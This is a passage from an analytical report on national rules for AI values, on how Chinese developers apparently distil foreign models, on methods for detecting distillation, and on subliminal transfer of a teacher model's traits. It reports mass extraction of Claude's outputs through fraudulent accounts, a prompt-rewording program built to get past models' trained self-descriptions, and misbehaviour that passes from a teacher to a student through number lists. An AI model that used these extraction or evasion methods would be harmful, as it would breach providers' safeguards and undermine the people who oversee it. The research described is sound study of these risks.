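Supporters of the order can say that the government is only choosing what to buy. The order says that the federal government should hesitate to regulate models in the private market, and a company can ignore the order by not selling to federal agencies. It can also sell the government a version with a separate system prompt and leave the public product unchanged. Any large customer may ask for accurate answers that don't lecture its staff, and a vendor can apparently disclose a slant instead of removing it.

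Critics reply that the order picks out one side's ideas. Scholars argue with evidence about whether systemic racism exists, and the order takes a position by listing the concept among the distortions of an ideology. The Congressional Black Caucus Foundation, in an explainer also titled *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), called the implications for Black communities deeply concerning. Developers also may not keep the government's version separate. Changing a system prompt is cheap, but retraining is expensive, so a developer that adjusts the underlying model for its largest customer will probably sell the adjusted model to everyone.

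The final clause has reduced this worry but not ended it. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement scholar at George Washington University, told FedScoop that the changes reflect how unworkable the original requirement was, both technically and contractually. *'Hallelujah'* (Will, 2026) collects reactions from her and others. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, feared that officials could label content they dislike "ideological" and refuse to work with its maker. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a policy group, thought the duty of objectivity still left officials some room to pressure vendors, though much less than the drafts had.

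The order is best described as a procurement condition with the content of a value mandate. It specifies which ideas the state considers distortions, but it applies only to the government's own purchases. As worded, the October clause is much closer to an ordinary specification. How neutral it is in practice will depend on the government's tests and on what the people who write them consider ideological.

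### Russia's sovereign and national models

President Putin signed Russia's first dedicated AI law in July 2026. It covers large models, which it defines as programs with at least 1 billion parameters that can do many intellectual tasks at a human level, according to Interfax's *Russian president signs law on developing AI technologies* (2026).

Russia's AI law creates two categories of model, "sovereign" and "national". Models in both must comply with Russian legislation and with traditional spiritual and moral values, as Goncharuk (2026) reported in *Putin Signs Framework Law on AI Regulation* in the government newspaper Rossiyskaya Gazeta. Sovereign models may contain only Russian components, while national models may also contain open foreign ones. Under the June version of the bill, only models in these categories could claim state support or run on critical infrastructure, according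 to www1.ru's *AI Law "Lost its Teeth"* (2026). Their makers also gain access to state data, according to Life.ru's *Putin Signs Law on Developing and Deploying AI Models in Russia* (2026). In *Sber Fits the Sovereign Model, Yandex the National One*, Antipov (2026) judged that, of the country's two main developers, the bank Sber fitted the sovereign category and the internet company Yandex the national one.

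In October 2026 Tatyana Matveeva, a senior official in Russia's presidential administration, said that the government was still drafting the by-laws on which models count as national or sovereign, including how they must respect national cultural and spiritual values (Samusenko (2026), in *By-laws on Spiritual Values in Artificial Intelligence*). Until those by-laws are finished, a developer cannot show that its model meets the values requirement.

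The drafters can draw on a 2022 presidential decree that lists Russia's traditional values, among them patriotism, a strong family, collectivism and the priority of the spiritual over the material. If the by-laws require tests for these values, a model that favours personal choice over family duty could fail in Russia even if it passed in China.

Earlier versions of the law were harsher on foreign technology. The first draft covered the entire AI market, according to the law firm Pepeliaev Group's *The First Dedicated Law Concerning AI* (2026). National Capital's *Government Policy in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that by May the government had removed restrictions on training data and let developers use any available dataset. The June text did not ban foreign models, according to the radio station BFM's *Russian AI Bill Shifts Focus to Foundation Language Models* (2026). The signed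 law also protects Russian developers from copyright claims when they train on publicly available material, Goncharuk reports.

Whether a model qualifies as sovereign depends largely on what counts as a component. Anton Tkachev, a member of the Duma's information policy committee, said that a sovereign model must be Russian in every part, from the hardware to the "brains" (Rubanov, 2026, *Duma Explains Sovereign and National AI Models*). Taken literally, that would exclude any model trained on Nvidia chips. If the by-laws count only hardware, code and weights, a company could train a model from scratch on ChatGPT's answers and still call it sovereign. Under the same rules, a version of Qwen fine-tuned entirely on Russian novels could qualify as national at best. China's 2024 rule on base models had the same weakness.

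The law firm Denuo's *State Duma adopts draft law on regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the Russian law as a framework that mainly offers incentives to developers. That makes it closer to the American order than to China's mandate. But critical infrastructure in Russia includes private banks and power companies, so a rule allowing only approved models there would apply to much more than the state's own purchases.

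### The rules compared

| Rule | Whose values | Models covered | How a developer shows compliance | Foreign models and outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China: mandate | Core socialist values, tested as a list of risks | Generative AI services for the public in mainland China | Self-assessment and filing | No ban on foreign base models in the 2025 standard; developers must record which AI service wrote their fine-tuning data |
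| US order and memo: procurement condition | Truth-seeking and neutrality, with DEI named in the order as a dogma | Language models that federal agencies buy, outside national security systems | Documents, plus bias tests if the agency asks | Agencies may ask about training abroad and changes made for other governments; no question about outputs |
| US purchasing clause: procurement condition | Accuracy and objectivity | Language models bought through GSA that handle government data | Reasonable efforts, documents on request, the government's own tests | Some limits on foreign control, looser for fully open models |
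| Russia: condition for official status | Traditional spiritual and moral values | Large models that seek sovereign or national status | By-laws still in draft | Open foreign components in national models only; position of outputs unclear |
| State-funded model | Those the funder chooses | The funded model alone | Whatever the funder requires | The funder's choice |

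## How foreign model outputs enter training, and how it can be shown

A Chinese developer can collect a foreign model's answers, have the model grade or rewrite other text, download a dataset that the model wrote, pick up its text in a web crawl, or start from its weights. A company that crawls the web, unlike one that collects answers, may train on a foreign model's writing without knowing it. Most developers keep their training data private, so the public evidence comes mainly from research papers and from the American companies whose models supplied the text.

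### Answers from a foreign company's model

The simplest route is to send a foreign model questions and keep its answers. The Shanghai team obtained its 10,750 mathematics examples from o1 this way, and warned that developers who rely too heavily on distillation will depend on other people's breakthroughs. The Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents, carried by AsiaOne in November 2026, includes newer cases, such as a February 2026 paper in which researchers from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the food-delivery company Meituan had GPT-4o write plans for coordinating several AI agents on a programming problem. They used the plans to help train a smaller model to organise such work. An earlier Reuters review of more than 80 papers and patents found military researchers training Chinese systems on outputs from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese military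 researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026).

These documents show that the practice is widespread, but they don't reliably show how common it is. Academics name their teacher model because readers expect them to describe their methods. A company with a commercial product has much less reason to do so, and neither Alibaba nor Meituan answered Reuters' requests for comment.

A developer who collects training data by questioning a foreign model chooses the model, writes the questions and can read every answer. It can therefore easily record the provider, version and date, as China's data standard requires for fine-tuning data. A developer who buys ready-made answers from a data company knows only what the supplier recorded about their origin.

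### Foreign models as graders and editors

Developers also use foreign models to improve or judge existing text. In an April 2025 paper, Alibaba researchers used two OpenAI models, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, to write non-Chinese training examples. The answers were polished and graded before the team used them to train smaller versions of Qwen, AsiaOne reports.

According to Anthropic, besides having Claude grade answers, DeepSeek showed it finished responses and asked it to write the reasoning that might have led to them. The student model would then learn to imitate Claude's reasoning, even if the responses came from another source.

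DeepSeek also asked Claude for "censorship-safe" versions of political questions. Everything else on Anthropic's list for the three companies is a skill, such as coding or using software tools. With these requests, DeepSeek apparently wanted Claude's help with how to handle politics, so any effect on its own models would be deliberate rather than value leakage.

Using a foreign model to grade answers is harder to trace afterwards than collecting its answers. The developer knows about the grading at the time, but a year later the dataset may contain only the answers that scored well, all written by the developer's own model. The foreign model's preferences would still have determined which answers were kept. It is doubtful whether a score falls under the recording duty in China's data standard.

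### Open datasets and the web

A developer can use a foreign model's outputs without querying the model, because other people have already collected them. Alpaca-GPT4, a set of instructions with answers written by GPT-4, dates from 2023. *The Shape of Ownership* (September 2026), a paper on proving who owns a model, still used it for 600 to 1,000 of the 1,000 examples in each of its training sets. The dataset was a convenient source of general-purpose material to mix with mathematics questions.

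The name of the Alpaca-GPT4 dataset identifies its teacher model, but other datasets have more complicated origins. *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (Rawat, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes X-Coder, a programming model built on Alibaba's Qwen3-8B. X-Coder was trained on questions from OpenAI's o3-mini and answers from several models, including DeepSeek-R1 and a larger Qwen. A developer who checked only which models wrote the answers could easily mistake such data for purely Chinese. Once someone merges several datasets of this kind and publishes the result under a new name, the next user depends on that person's notes to trace the data's origins.

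Model outputs are harder to trace in web text, which usually has no notes on where it came from. People post chatbots' answers on forums, blogs and code-sharing sites, and the crawlers that gather text for pre-training pick them up. In *Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation*, Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2025) found that the base version of Qwen2.5-7B often identified itself as GPT, and they suggest such text in the training data as a likely cause. They think thorough cleaning could perhaps remove it, but that the cost makes this impractical on a large scale.

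Developers can hardly detect foreign model outputs that enter their training data through web pages. They didn't choose to use a foreign model, and the pages are rarely labeled with the model that wrote them. China's recording duty applies to fine-tuning data, so it doesn't cover most of this text.

### Foreign weights

DeepSeek openly fine-tuned two of Meta's Llama models on the outputs of its own R1 and published them with both R1 and Llama in their names, for example DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B. The outputs came from a Chinese model, but the fine-tuned models still started with whatever Meta, an American company, had put into Llama.

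A developer who builds on a foreign model's weights knows which model it started from, but may not know what that model was trained on. One who starts from Llama, for example, inherits the effects of all Meta's training data, including any text from other companies' models, and cannot list that data in a provenance record because Meta hasn't published it.

### What American companies and agencies allege

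In February 2026, Anthropic reported over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, based on its own logs. It relied chiefly on the technical details that accompany each request, and in some cases on confirmation from other companies that had seen the same activity. It says it traced DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers. MiniMax's campaign was still running when Anthropic found it, and MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release.

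On 8 September 2026, the NSA, the FBI and the American cybersecurity agency CISA accused six companies of distilling U.S. AI models in a joint advisory. The agencies wrote that distillation is "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' strategy, as quoted in CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*. The table combines Anthropic's figures with the summary of the advisory in SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026).

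| Company | Anthropic, February 2026 | American agencies, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 exchanges: reasoning, grading, rewriting of political questions | Versions of Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok, used for R1 and V3 |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million: agents, coding, data analysis, computer use, vision | Claude Fable 5 for Kimi K3 and GPT-4o for Kimi K2, among others |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million: coding agents and tool use | Claude and Gemini, for M2 |
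| Alibaba | Not named | Claude and GPT-5, for Qwen's customer service and agent work |
| StepFun | Not named | Claude and GPT-5 variants, for Step 4's coding and agent work |
| Z.AI | Not named | Billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, for step-by-step reasoning |

The advisory is unusually specific, but parts of it need careful reading. The agencies list GPT-5 among the teacher models for DeepSeek's R1 and V3, but GPT-5 came out in August 2025, seven months after R1's first release. The claim can therefore only concern later updates of those models, not the versions that made DeepSeek famous. The agencies also wrote that the Chinese government was "likely" aware of the campaigns. SecureWorld notes that they present this as an inference and give no direct evidence that the state directed or coordinated anything.

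A company's logs can show what someone collected, but not whether they then used it for training. Anthropic comes closest to showing use in training with MiniMax, where it matched the timing of the requests to MiniMax's public plans for a new model. Logs can also mislead, because a provider has to pick out unauthorised distillation from a vast volume of legitimate requests, a difficulty O'Brien describes in *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies exploiting AI models*. One company's logs also provide no evidence about another company's models.

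Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House science office, also said in April 2026 that distillation can remove the guardrails that keep a model's outputs "ideologically neutral and truth-seeking", according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). Neutrality and truth-seeking are the two principles in the executive order on "woke AI". Kratsios, like Anthropic in its warning about lost safeguards, assumes that the teacher's values mostly don't pass to the student.

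### The replies

China's commerce ministry answered the advisory the next day. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), in the state-run Global Times, reports that a spokesperson called the allegations groundless and described distillation as a common and essentially neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones. The ministry promised countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese companies on these grounds. The foreign ministry credited China's progress to self-reliance. *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears* (Stan, 2026) reports that the foreign ministry did not dispute the particulars, and that none of the six companies is publicly known to have done so.

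"Neutral technique" is a fair description of distillation in general, and the American agencies accept it. The complaint is about the scale of the collection and the breach of the providers' terms, which that description doesn't address. The Chinese side seems to have gone a little further in private. An American official told Reuters that Chinese regulators, at a July meeting with American officials in Chengdu, said they were open to acting where distillation amounted to theft of intellectual property, but made no concrete commitment.

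Nathan Lambert replied to Anthropic's report in his newsletter, Interconnects, with *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, which questioned how much the distillation had mattered. He thought 150,000 exchanges were barely a substantive experiment for a company like DeepSeek, probably the work of a small team, and expected them to have a negligible effect on its next model. Moonshot and MiniMax collected far more, together 150 to 400 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) if each exchange ran to between 10,000 and 25,000 tokens. That much material could noticeably improve a model, since the fine-tuning set for Olmo 3, an American open model that Lambert worked on, had about 20 billion tokens.

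On the same assumption, DeepSeek's share would be between 1.5 and 3.75 billion tokens. That is small, but Lambert was judging the effect on skills. A quantity that does little for a model's coding might still affect its manner. The Shanghai team changed Qwen's advice on unrelated subjects with a fourteenth as many examples, although DeepSeek would presumably have mixed Claude's answers with far more data from elsewhere.

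In Interconnects, Lambert gives reasons to doubt that distillation explains most of the Chinese companies' progress. Training on a stronger model's outputs sometimes makes the student worse, for reasons that researchers have to work out case by case. Reinforcement learning also needs the student's own attempts at a problem, which a company cannot buy from another company. A US official told Reuters that Washington sees distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, but two people familiar with Chinese developers' work called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Lambert's view is closer to the second, though he concedes that outsiders do not know how much the companies collected from other American models.

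### When a model names itself as another

Anyone without the developer's records or the provider's logs has to look for evidence in the finished model. The best-known sign of training on foreign model outputs is a Chinese model that, when asked who made it, answers OpenAI or Anthropic.

Lee and colleagues tested whether models would misidentify themselves. They started with 50 prompts about a model's maker, partners and location, and used a program that repeatedly rewords prompts to get past a model's trained self-description. Another model then judged the replies. GLM-4-Plus (from Zhipu, now Z.AI), Alibaba's Qwen-Max and DeepSeek-V3 gave suspicious answers most often, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Doubao, from the Chinese company ByteDance, gave almost none. Of the replies in which Qwen-Max gave a false identity, 32 per cent referred to Claude, and some closely matched Claude's wording.

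DeepSeek-V3 took on another model's identity in 25 per cent of attempts, but part of this effect came from the prompts. The figure fell to 7 per cent when Lee and colleagues excluded prompts that contained identity-related words. Llama, Gemini and GPT also all invented an answer when asked who developed "PersonGPT", which doesn't exist.

Web contamination is a larger problem. Lee and colleagues compared several base models with the versions that had gone through instruction training, and recorded how often each took on a false identity:

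| Model | Base version | After instruction training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 20.8% | 0.1% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 17.1% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 21.1% | 0.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16.0% | 6.9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 28.8% | 8.2% |

Lee and colleagues conclude that base models show "higher distillation degrees", but web contamination seems to explain their results better than distillation does. The highest figure belongs to an American model from Meta, which had legal reasons not to train on a rival's answers. A base model has also not been trained to say who it is, so when asked, it continues with whatever name most often follows such questions on the web, which for a chatbot has often been ChatGPT.

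The second column of figures shows that a clean result is only weak evidence that a model didn't learn from another model's outputs. A modest amount of fine-tuning removed the sign from Qwen almost completely, without removing anything else the model had learned from the same text. The test also missed Phi-4, which Microsoft explicitly designed to learn from GPT. Phi-4 mostly answered that Microsoft had built it, alone or with OpenAI, and it didn't have the highest score. Its developers had evidently cleaned up the data on this one subject.

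### Similar answers

A tester can also compare what two models write. Lee and colleagues gave twelve models the same questions and had a model score how closely each response resembled GPT-4o's in style, structure and content, from 1 to 5. Llama scored lowest at 3.63, while DeepSeek-V3 scored 4.10 and Qwen-Max 4.17. An earlier version of GPT-4o scored only 4.24, about 0.6 points above Llama.

The mathematics questions show the weakness of treating similarity as evidence of training on another model's outputs. Qwen2.5-72B and Phi-4 both scored 4.40 on these questions, above the 4.31 of OpenAI's own earlier version. Good solutions to the same problem tend to resemble each other, however the models were trained. Two models may also be alike because they were trained on the same web pages or on the outputs of the same third model.

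To check the measure, Lee and colleagues fine-tuned a small Qwen model on the test data, and its similarity score on one set of questions rose from 3.55 after one pass to 4.22 after three. This confirms that copying raises similarity, but it doesn't rule out other causes of a high score, which an accuser would need to do.

### Recognising a teacher's style

Rawat and colleagues get much better results by asking how a model has changed. They take the suspect and an earlier version of it, and measure how predictable each finds a candidate teacher's text. If ℓ is the average of −log p over the tokens of that text, where p is the probability a model gives to each token, the candidate's score is

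ℓ(earlier version) − ℓ(suspect).

A high score means that the model assigns the teacher's text a much higher probability than its earlier version did. The tester repeats this for several candidate teachers, and the one with the highest score is the most likely source. Subtracting the earlier version's result removes much of what the two versions share, including the effects of old web text and of some teachers being easier to predict.

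The researchers trained 19 small models, each on one of three teachers' answers, and the method picked the right teacher from four candidates every time. Counting shared phrases, a more direct comparison of style, worked every time when Llama was the teacher but never when the teacher was OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS. The new method also picked the right teacher from ten candidates for seven published models that had learned from DeepSeek-R1. In a separate trial, 32 training examples were enough to make a small student's teacher identifiable.

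Those tests assumed that the true teacher was among the candidates. In a real investigation it may not be, and the tester must also decide whether the top score is high enough to count as evidence. When Rawat and colleagues removed the true teacher and used a threshold that had been set without it, the method wrongly named another model in 5 of 19 cases. It also detected only one of the seven students of Llama, which doesn't write out long reasoning.

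Identifying the teacher is harder still when its reasoning is hidden. When the method was given only R1's final answers, without the reasoning, its accuracy at naming the teacher fell to zero. OpenAI doesn't reveal o1's full reasoning, and other American companies hide or summarise theirs, so the method is weakest for the teachers that Washington is worried about. The use of unusual typographical characters can partly substitute for the missing reasoning in o1's case, because o1 uses them more often than other models and models trained on its outputs do the same. But Google's Gemma 3 12B, which nobody expects to have learned from o1, showed a weaker form of the same pattern.

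When Rawat and colleagues applied these tools to models with an unknown history, R1 came out as the likeliest teacher of Alibaba's QwQ-32B, and o1 ranked near the top for R1. They call this a preliminary exploration, and the R1 result in particular looks shaky. The sign from o1's characters was more than ten times stronger in R1 than in small models that the team had deliberately trained on o1. The earlier version they used for comparison was a much older DeepSeek model, which probably accounts for some of that. (One of the authors works at OpenAI, which also helped to fund the research and has itself accused DeepSeek of distillation.)

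If both results are right, though, text from an American model could have influenced Alibaba's model through a Chinese one. Alibaba's provenance record would correctly list DeepSeek as the source and list no foreign output. Rawat and colleagues also leave open which model their method would identify if one teacher wrote the data and another rewrote it.

Chen and Du (2026), in *Poster*, train stand-ins for the suspect model, some on the teacher's reasoning and some only on reference answers, and see which group the suspect resembles. In a preliminary trial with a small Llama as the suspect and a Qwen teacher, the method identified every distilled model at a significance level of 2 per cent. An auditor would need to know roughly how the suspect was built and have the resources to train several copies, which is feasible for a model of 3 billion parameters but probably not for one several hundred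 times larger.

### Watermarks

The methods above look for traces that the teacher left by chance, but a provider can also plant a trace deliberately. A language model picks each next token partly at random, and the provider can replace that randomness with numbers computed from a secret key and the preceding tokens. The text reads normally, but somebody with the key can check whether the token choices match it. A student that trains on enough of this text picks up a slight preference for the same choices.

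*TextSeal* showed in May 2026 that student models can inherit a watermark from the outputs they are trained on. Three different watermarks all passed to students built on a small Qwen model. Training on watermarked solutions improved the students' mathematics about as much as training on unmarked ones, with reported gains of 10 to 15 per cent on a standard test, so a developer would have no obvious reason to suspect the data.

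Chang, Elsahar and colleagues (2026), in *Watermark Basins*, made the trace easier to find. Their team at Meta asks the suspect model for solutions to a set of problems, and has the teacher write solutions to other problems under its real key and under many decoy keys that it has never used in public. A small separate model then serves as a measuring instrument. For each batch of text, the researchers calculate the direction in which training on that batch would push the small model's weights. They subtract the directions that unwatermarked models have in common, which mostly reflect the mathematics, and compare what is left of the suspect's direction with that of each key. The result is

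p = (1 + number of decoys that match at least as well as the real key) / (number of decoys + 1).

If the real key scores higher than all 999 decoys, the p-value is 0.001. A suspect model that never learned from text generated with the real key is no more likely to rank that key first than any decoy, so the tester knows the false-alarm rate in advance. None of the other methods provides that rate so directly.

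At a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent, the test detected 79 per cent of distilled students when the watermark depended on one preceding token and 45 per cent when it depended on three. The best earlier method detected 29 and 1.3 per cent respectively. Compressing the student or training it with reinforcement learning didn't remove the trace. Further training on clean text can make the trace harder to detect in the student's outputs, but it remains easy to find in the weights, which a tester can download if the model is open-weight.

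All the students had at most 8.2 billion parameters and had learned mathematics from a single teacher, so it is unknown how well this works on a model of DeepSeek's size trained on a mixture of sources. *WoE Wrote It?* (2026), which tests a different watermark, reports a false-alarm rate slightly above the intended 1 per cent for students of an unmarked teacher. Rawat and colleagues add that, according to recent work, later training can often weaken or remove watermarks.

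Watermarks also can't identify text generated before they were introduced. Anthropic adds them to text from Claude models released since August 2026, according to Chang and colleagues, so this method can't trace the 16 million exchanges it reported in February. A watermark also couldn't reveal that a foreign model was used as a grader if that model supplied only scores.

### Whether a regulator could rely on these tests

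Only watermark tests have a low enough false-positive rate to justify a penalty. At a rate of 0.1 per cent, a regulator who tested 1,000 innocent models against one provider's key would wrongly accuse about one. Testing each model against ten providers' keys would raise that to about ten, unless the regulator set a stricter threshold. The test is much less useful for clearing a company, because at the same threshold it missed 21 to 55 per cent of the models trained on the watermarked model's outputs.

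Even a correct positive result proves only that the model trained on text watermarked with the provider's key, not how the developer obtained it. The text could have come from an API, an open dataset or web pages where customers had posted Claude's answers. The student models in the experiments trained directly on the teacher's solutions, so it isn't clear how much watermarked text a web crawl would need to contain before a model tested positive. As more of the web comes from watermarked models, accused developers will find it easier to attribute a positive result to web data, and sometimes they will be right.

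A model that calls itself Claude, or a high score on Rawat and colleagues' test, is enough reason to ask the developer questions. Treating either as proof would be unfair, given Llama's 28.8 per cent and the five false accusations out of 19. Similarity scores don't justify even an inquiry, at least for mathematics.

China's regulator would also struggle to use the strongest test. Chang and colleagues allow for an authorised third party to run it, but the teacher's owner must still supply text written under the secret key and the decoys. Anthropic, which doesn't sell Claude in China, is unlikely to do that for the Cyberspace Administration of China. More simply, the regulator can make a provider explain where its training data came from, but this works only for outputs the provider knows about and has recorded honestly.

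## How a teacher model's values pass to its student

A student model learns to write what its teacher would have written, including the teacher's opinions. When Bhatia and colleagues fine-tuned a small Llama model on GPT-3.5's conversations, the Llama model's answers on immigration became more neutral, like GPT-3.5's. A student can also acquire its teacher's preferences from text that contains no opinions, such as lists of numbers or solved arithmetic problems. Several teams have shown this in small models, using teachers they had deliberately given a strong preference. It is much less certain how far a Chinese developer's model would take on Claude's preferences by training on code that Claude wrote.

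### What the student copies

Distilling from text is ordinary fine-tuning on the teacher's responses. If the teacher answers a prompt x with the tokens y₁, y₂, …, yₙ, the loss, which training lowers, is

L = −[log p(y₁ | x) + log p(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log p(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)],

where p is the student's probability for each token, given everything before it. Lowering L means raising the probability of every token that the teacher chose.

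If the developer samples many responses from the teacher, the average loss on a prompt comes to

H(teacher) + KL(teacher ‖ student).

H measures how varied the teacher's responses are, and training the student does not change it. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's, and is zero only when the two are identical. Training therefore pushes the student to match all of the teacher's probabilities on those prompts, so whatever influenced the teacher's choice of words influences the student too.

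Suppose that at one point in an algebra solution, a teacher model writes "so" 60 per cent of the time and "therefore" 40 per cent. A more cautious version of the same teacher might write them 55 and 45 per cent of the time. Both versions get the algebra right, and no reader would notice the difference. But a student that trains on enough of the cautious teacher's solutions will also move to 55 and 45. That shift is harmless in itself, but the student uses the same weights for algebra and medical advice, so the weight changes that produce it may also change the student's medical advice.

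Some developers use on-policy distillation, in which the student writes the text and the teacher supplies, at each position, its probabilities for every possible next token. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's, which gives the student much more information per word than text alone would. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) uses this method in some of its experiments. A closed model such as Claude returns only text, so the method suits foreign open-weight models better.

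A developer can search the training text for opinions, such as answers about immigration, and delete or rewrite the ones it dislikes. But if a student can also pick up a preference from the teacher's answers to algebra problems, the developer has no obvious text to delete.

### Owls and lists of numbers

Alex Cloud and colleagues reported the best-known case in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. Gisler, He and Qiu describe the experiment in *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026). Cloud's team used a system prompt to tell a teacher model that it loved owls, then had it generate lists of numbers. They filtered out anything that referred to owls and fine-tuned a student copy of the same model on the rest. The student then named owls as its favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than before. Preferences also passed through computer code and step-by-step mathematics. A teacher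 trained to behave badly in general passed on its bad behaviour through numbers, even after the team had removed numbers with unpleasant associations.

The effect seemed to depend on teacher and student starting from the same model. Cloud's team explained this with an argument about gradients, the directions in which training pushes the weights. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Quantum Subliminal Learning*, restate it for a teacher and student that start from the same weights. Training has moved the teacher's weights by an amount Δ. Let J be the table of how much each output used in the distillation would change if each weight changed slightly. The student's first step then points in the direction JᵀJΔ, and its overlap with the teacher's own move is

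Δ · JᵀJΔ = ‖JΔ‖² ≥ 0.

A square cannot be negative, so the student's first step never goes against the teacher's change. The step goes partly in the same direction as that change whenever the teacher's outputs reflect any of it, even if the outputs are about an unrelated subject.

As Zhang and Chen point out, this guarantees only the first step, near the shared starting point. Real training takes thousands of steps. The argument also assumes a teacher whose weights have changed, while the owl teacher only had a different prompt. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) helps with the second problem by tracing the effect of such a prompt largely to a single direction in the teacher's internal activity. Students acquired almost none of the preference when the researchers removed that direction while the teacher wrote its data, but they did acquire it when the researchers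 added the direction to a model without the prompt.

*Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (Kitkana and Arora, 2026) followed a small image classifier throughout its training. The teacher had learned to read handwritten digits. The student began with the same initial weights as the teacher but was trained only to match three of the teacher's spare outputs on images of random noise. It never trained on digits, yet it learned to read 55 per cent of them correctly, compared with about 10 per cent for guessing.

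On 78 per cent of steps, the student's update overlapped with the direction that would have improved its reading of digits. The overlap was tiny, averaging less than 0.01 on a scale where 1 means the same direction. But when Kitkana and Arora removed the overlap at every step, accuracy fell to 10 per cent, while the student matched the spare outputs as well as before. A milder remedy, which keeps the student close to its original behaviour early in training and then gradually relaxes this constraint, reduced accuracy only to 49 per cent.

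Even a student that starts with the same weights as its teacher does not always pick up the teacher's traits. Zhang and Chen mainly study quantum computing, but they also tested ordinary networks that recognised both digits and clothes. They taught each teacher to confuse trousers with sandals, then trained a student only on the teacher's outputs for digits. The student picked up about 41 per cent of the confusion in a narrow, simple network, but practically none in two convolutional networks, a standard design for images. An ordinary task may reveal little about the teacher's weights, whereas the noise and spare outputs used in the earlier experiment revealed a lot.

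### Objections to the number experiments

The title of Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, gives their conclusion. LoRA is a cheap method of fine-tuning. It freezes each of the model's large weight matrices W₀ and trains a small addition to it,

W = W₀ + (α/r)BA,

where B and A are two thin matrices, r is their rank (in effect, how much room the addition has) and α sets its strength. Nief and colleagues repeated the animal experiments, mainly on Qwen2.5-7B, with 10,000 number lists for each dataset. As they raised the rank, the preference first grew and then shrank again. When they trained all the weights instead, it disappeared.

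The preference also depended heavily on the system prompt. Before training, Qwen named the wolf in 8.9 per cent of its answers. After training on a wolf-loving teacher's numbers, it named the wolf in up to 50.4 per cent with its usual system prompt in place, but the same student did so in only 12.9 per cent when the team removed the prompt for the test. Llama 3.1 did not show the effect.

Tang and colleagues produced subliminal learning with full fine-tuning in Pythia-160M, a small research model. Calling the effect an artifact of LoRA is therefore too strong, and a large company that trains all its model's weights cannot rule it out on that basis. Still, Pythia-160M is more than forty times smaller than the Qwen model, and the fragility that Nief and colleagues document for number lists looks real. Nief and colleagues also could not examine the OpenAI models in which Cloud's team had found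 the strongest effects, because OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works.

Researchers also dispute whether teacher and student must share a starting model. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that they must. On this account, the teacher scrambles its preference into numbers much as a random network would, and only a student with the same internal wiring can unscramble it. Tang and colleagues tested this by varying what the two models had in common and comparing each student with control students taught by a teacher without the preference.

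| Teacher and student | Students that beat every control | Median gain among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights and order of data | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Pythia models of different sizes | 18% | 1.9 points |
| Pythia and OLMo, a different design | 14% | 2.5 points |

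So the effect can occur through number lists even when the teacher and student start from different models, but it is then rare and mostly slight. To get their strongest cross-model results, Tang and colleagues often had to train the Pythia students for so long that the students' general language ability declined.

However, a teacher's preferences can pass to a different model when the student learns from the teacher's probabilities. In on-policy distillation, a preference for bears passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs, including pairs of Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 models. In 13 of the 30, the unrelated teacher passed on more of the preference than a teacher built from the student's own base model. A developer that distils from a foreign open-weight model this way should not rely on the difference between the two models to keep out the teacher's values.

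Testing the teacher beforehand may not help much either. Tang and colleagues trained some teachers to prefer bears, using made-up documents that stated the preference at either the start or the end. Both groups of teachers showed about the same preference for bears, but those trained on documents that stated it at the start passed on much less of it.

### Faithful paraphrases

Gisler and colleagues tested ordinary prose because few companies train their models on random numbers. They used GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, as both teacher and student. They told the teacher to love a particular animal and had it paraphrase 1,000 sentences on unrelated subjects, such as "The software update greatly improved system performance." A second model removed paraphrases that changed the meaning, and the team removed those with words linked to the animal. They then trained the student on 10,000 of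 the remaining paraphrases.

The student chose dolphins 19.1 points more often, and eagles 11.1 points more often, than a student trained on a neutral teacher's paraphrases. The gains for elephants and wolves were only two or three points, and the gain for owls was not statistically significant. The student's preference for dolphins rose by 18.1 points even when the dolphin-loving teacher paraphrased insults such as "Dolphins are vicious bullies who terrorize other sea-creatures". A neutral teacher's paraphrases of the same insults had no significant effect, so the frequent mention of dolphins does not explain the increase.

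This appears to contradict *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, which cites earlier work by Simon Schrodi and colleagues as showing that paraphrasing destroys the signal, but the two results can both be right. According to Gisler and colleagues, Schrodi's team reworded the task prompts, so the student's prompts no longer matched the teacher's. Here the teacher itself wrote the paraphrases, so every reworded sentence could carry the signal again.

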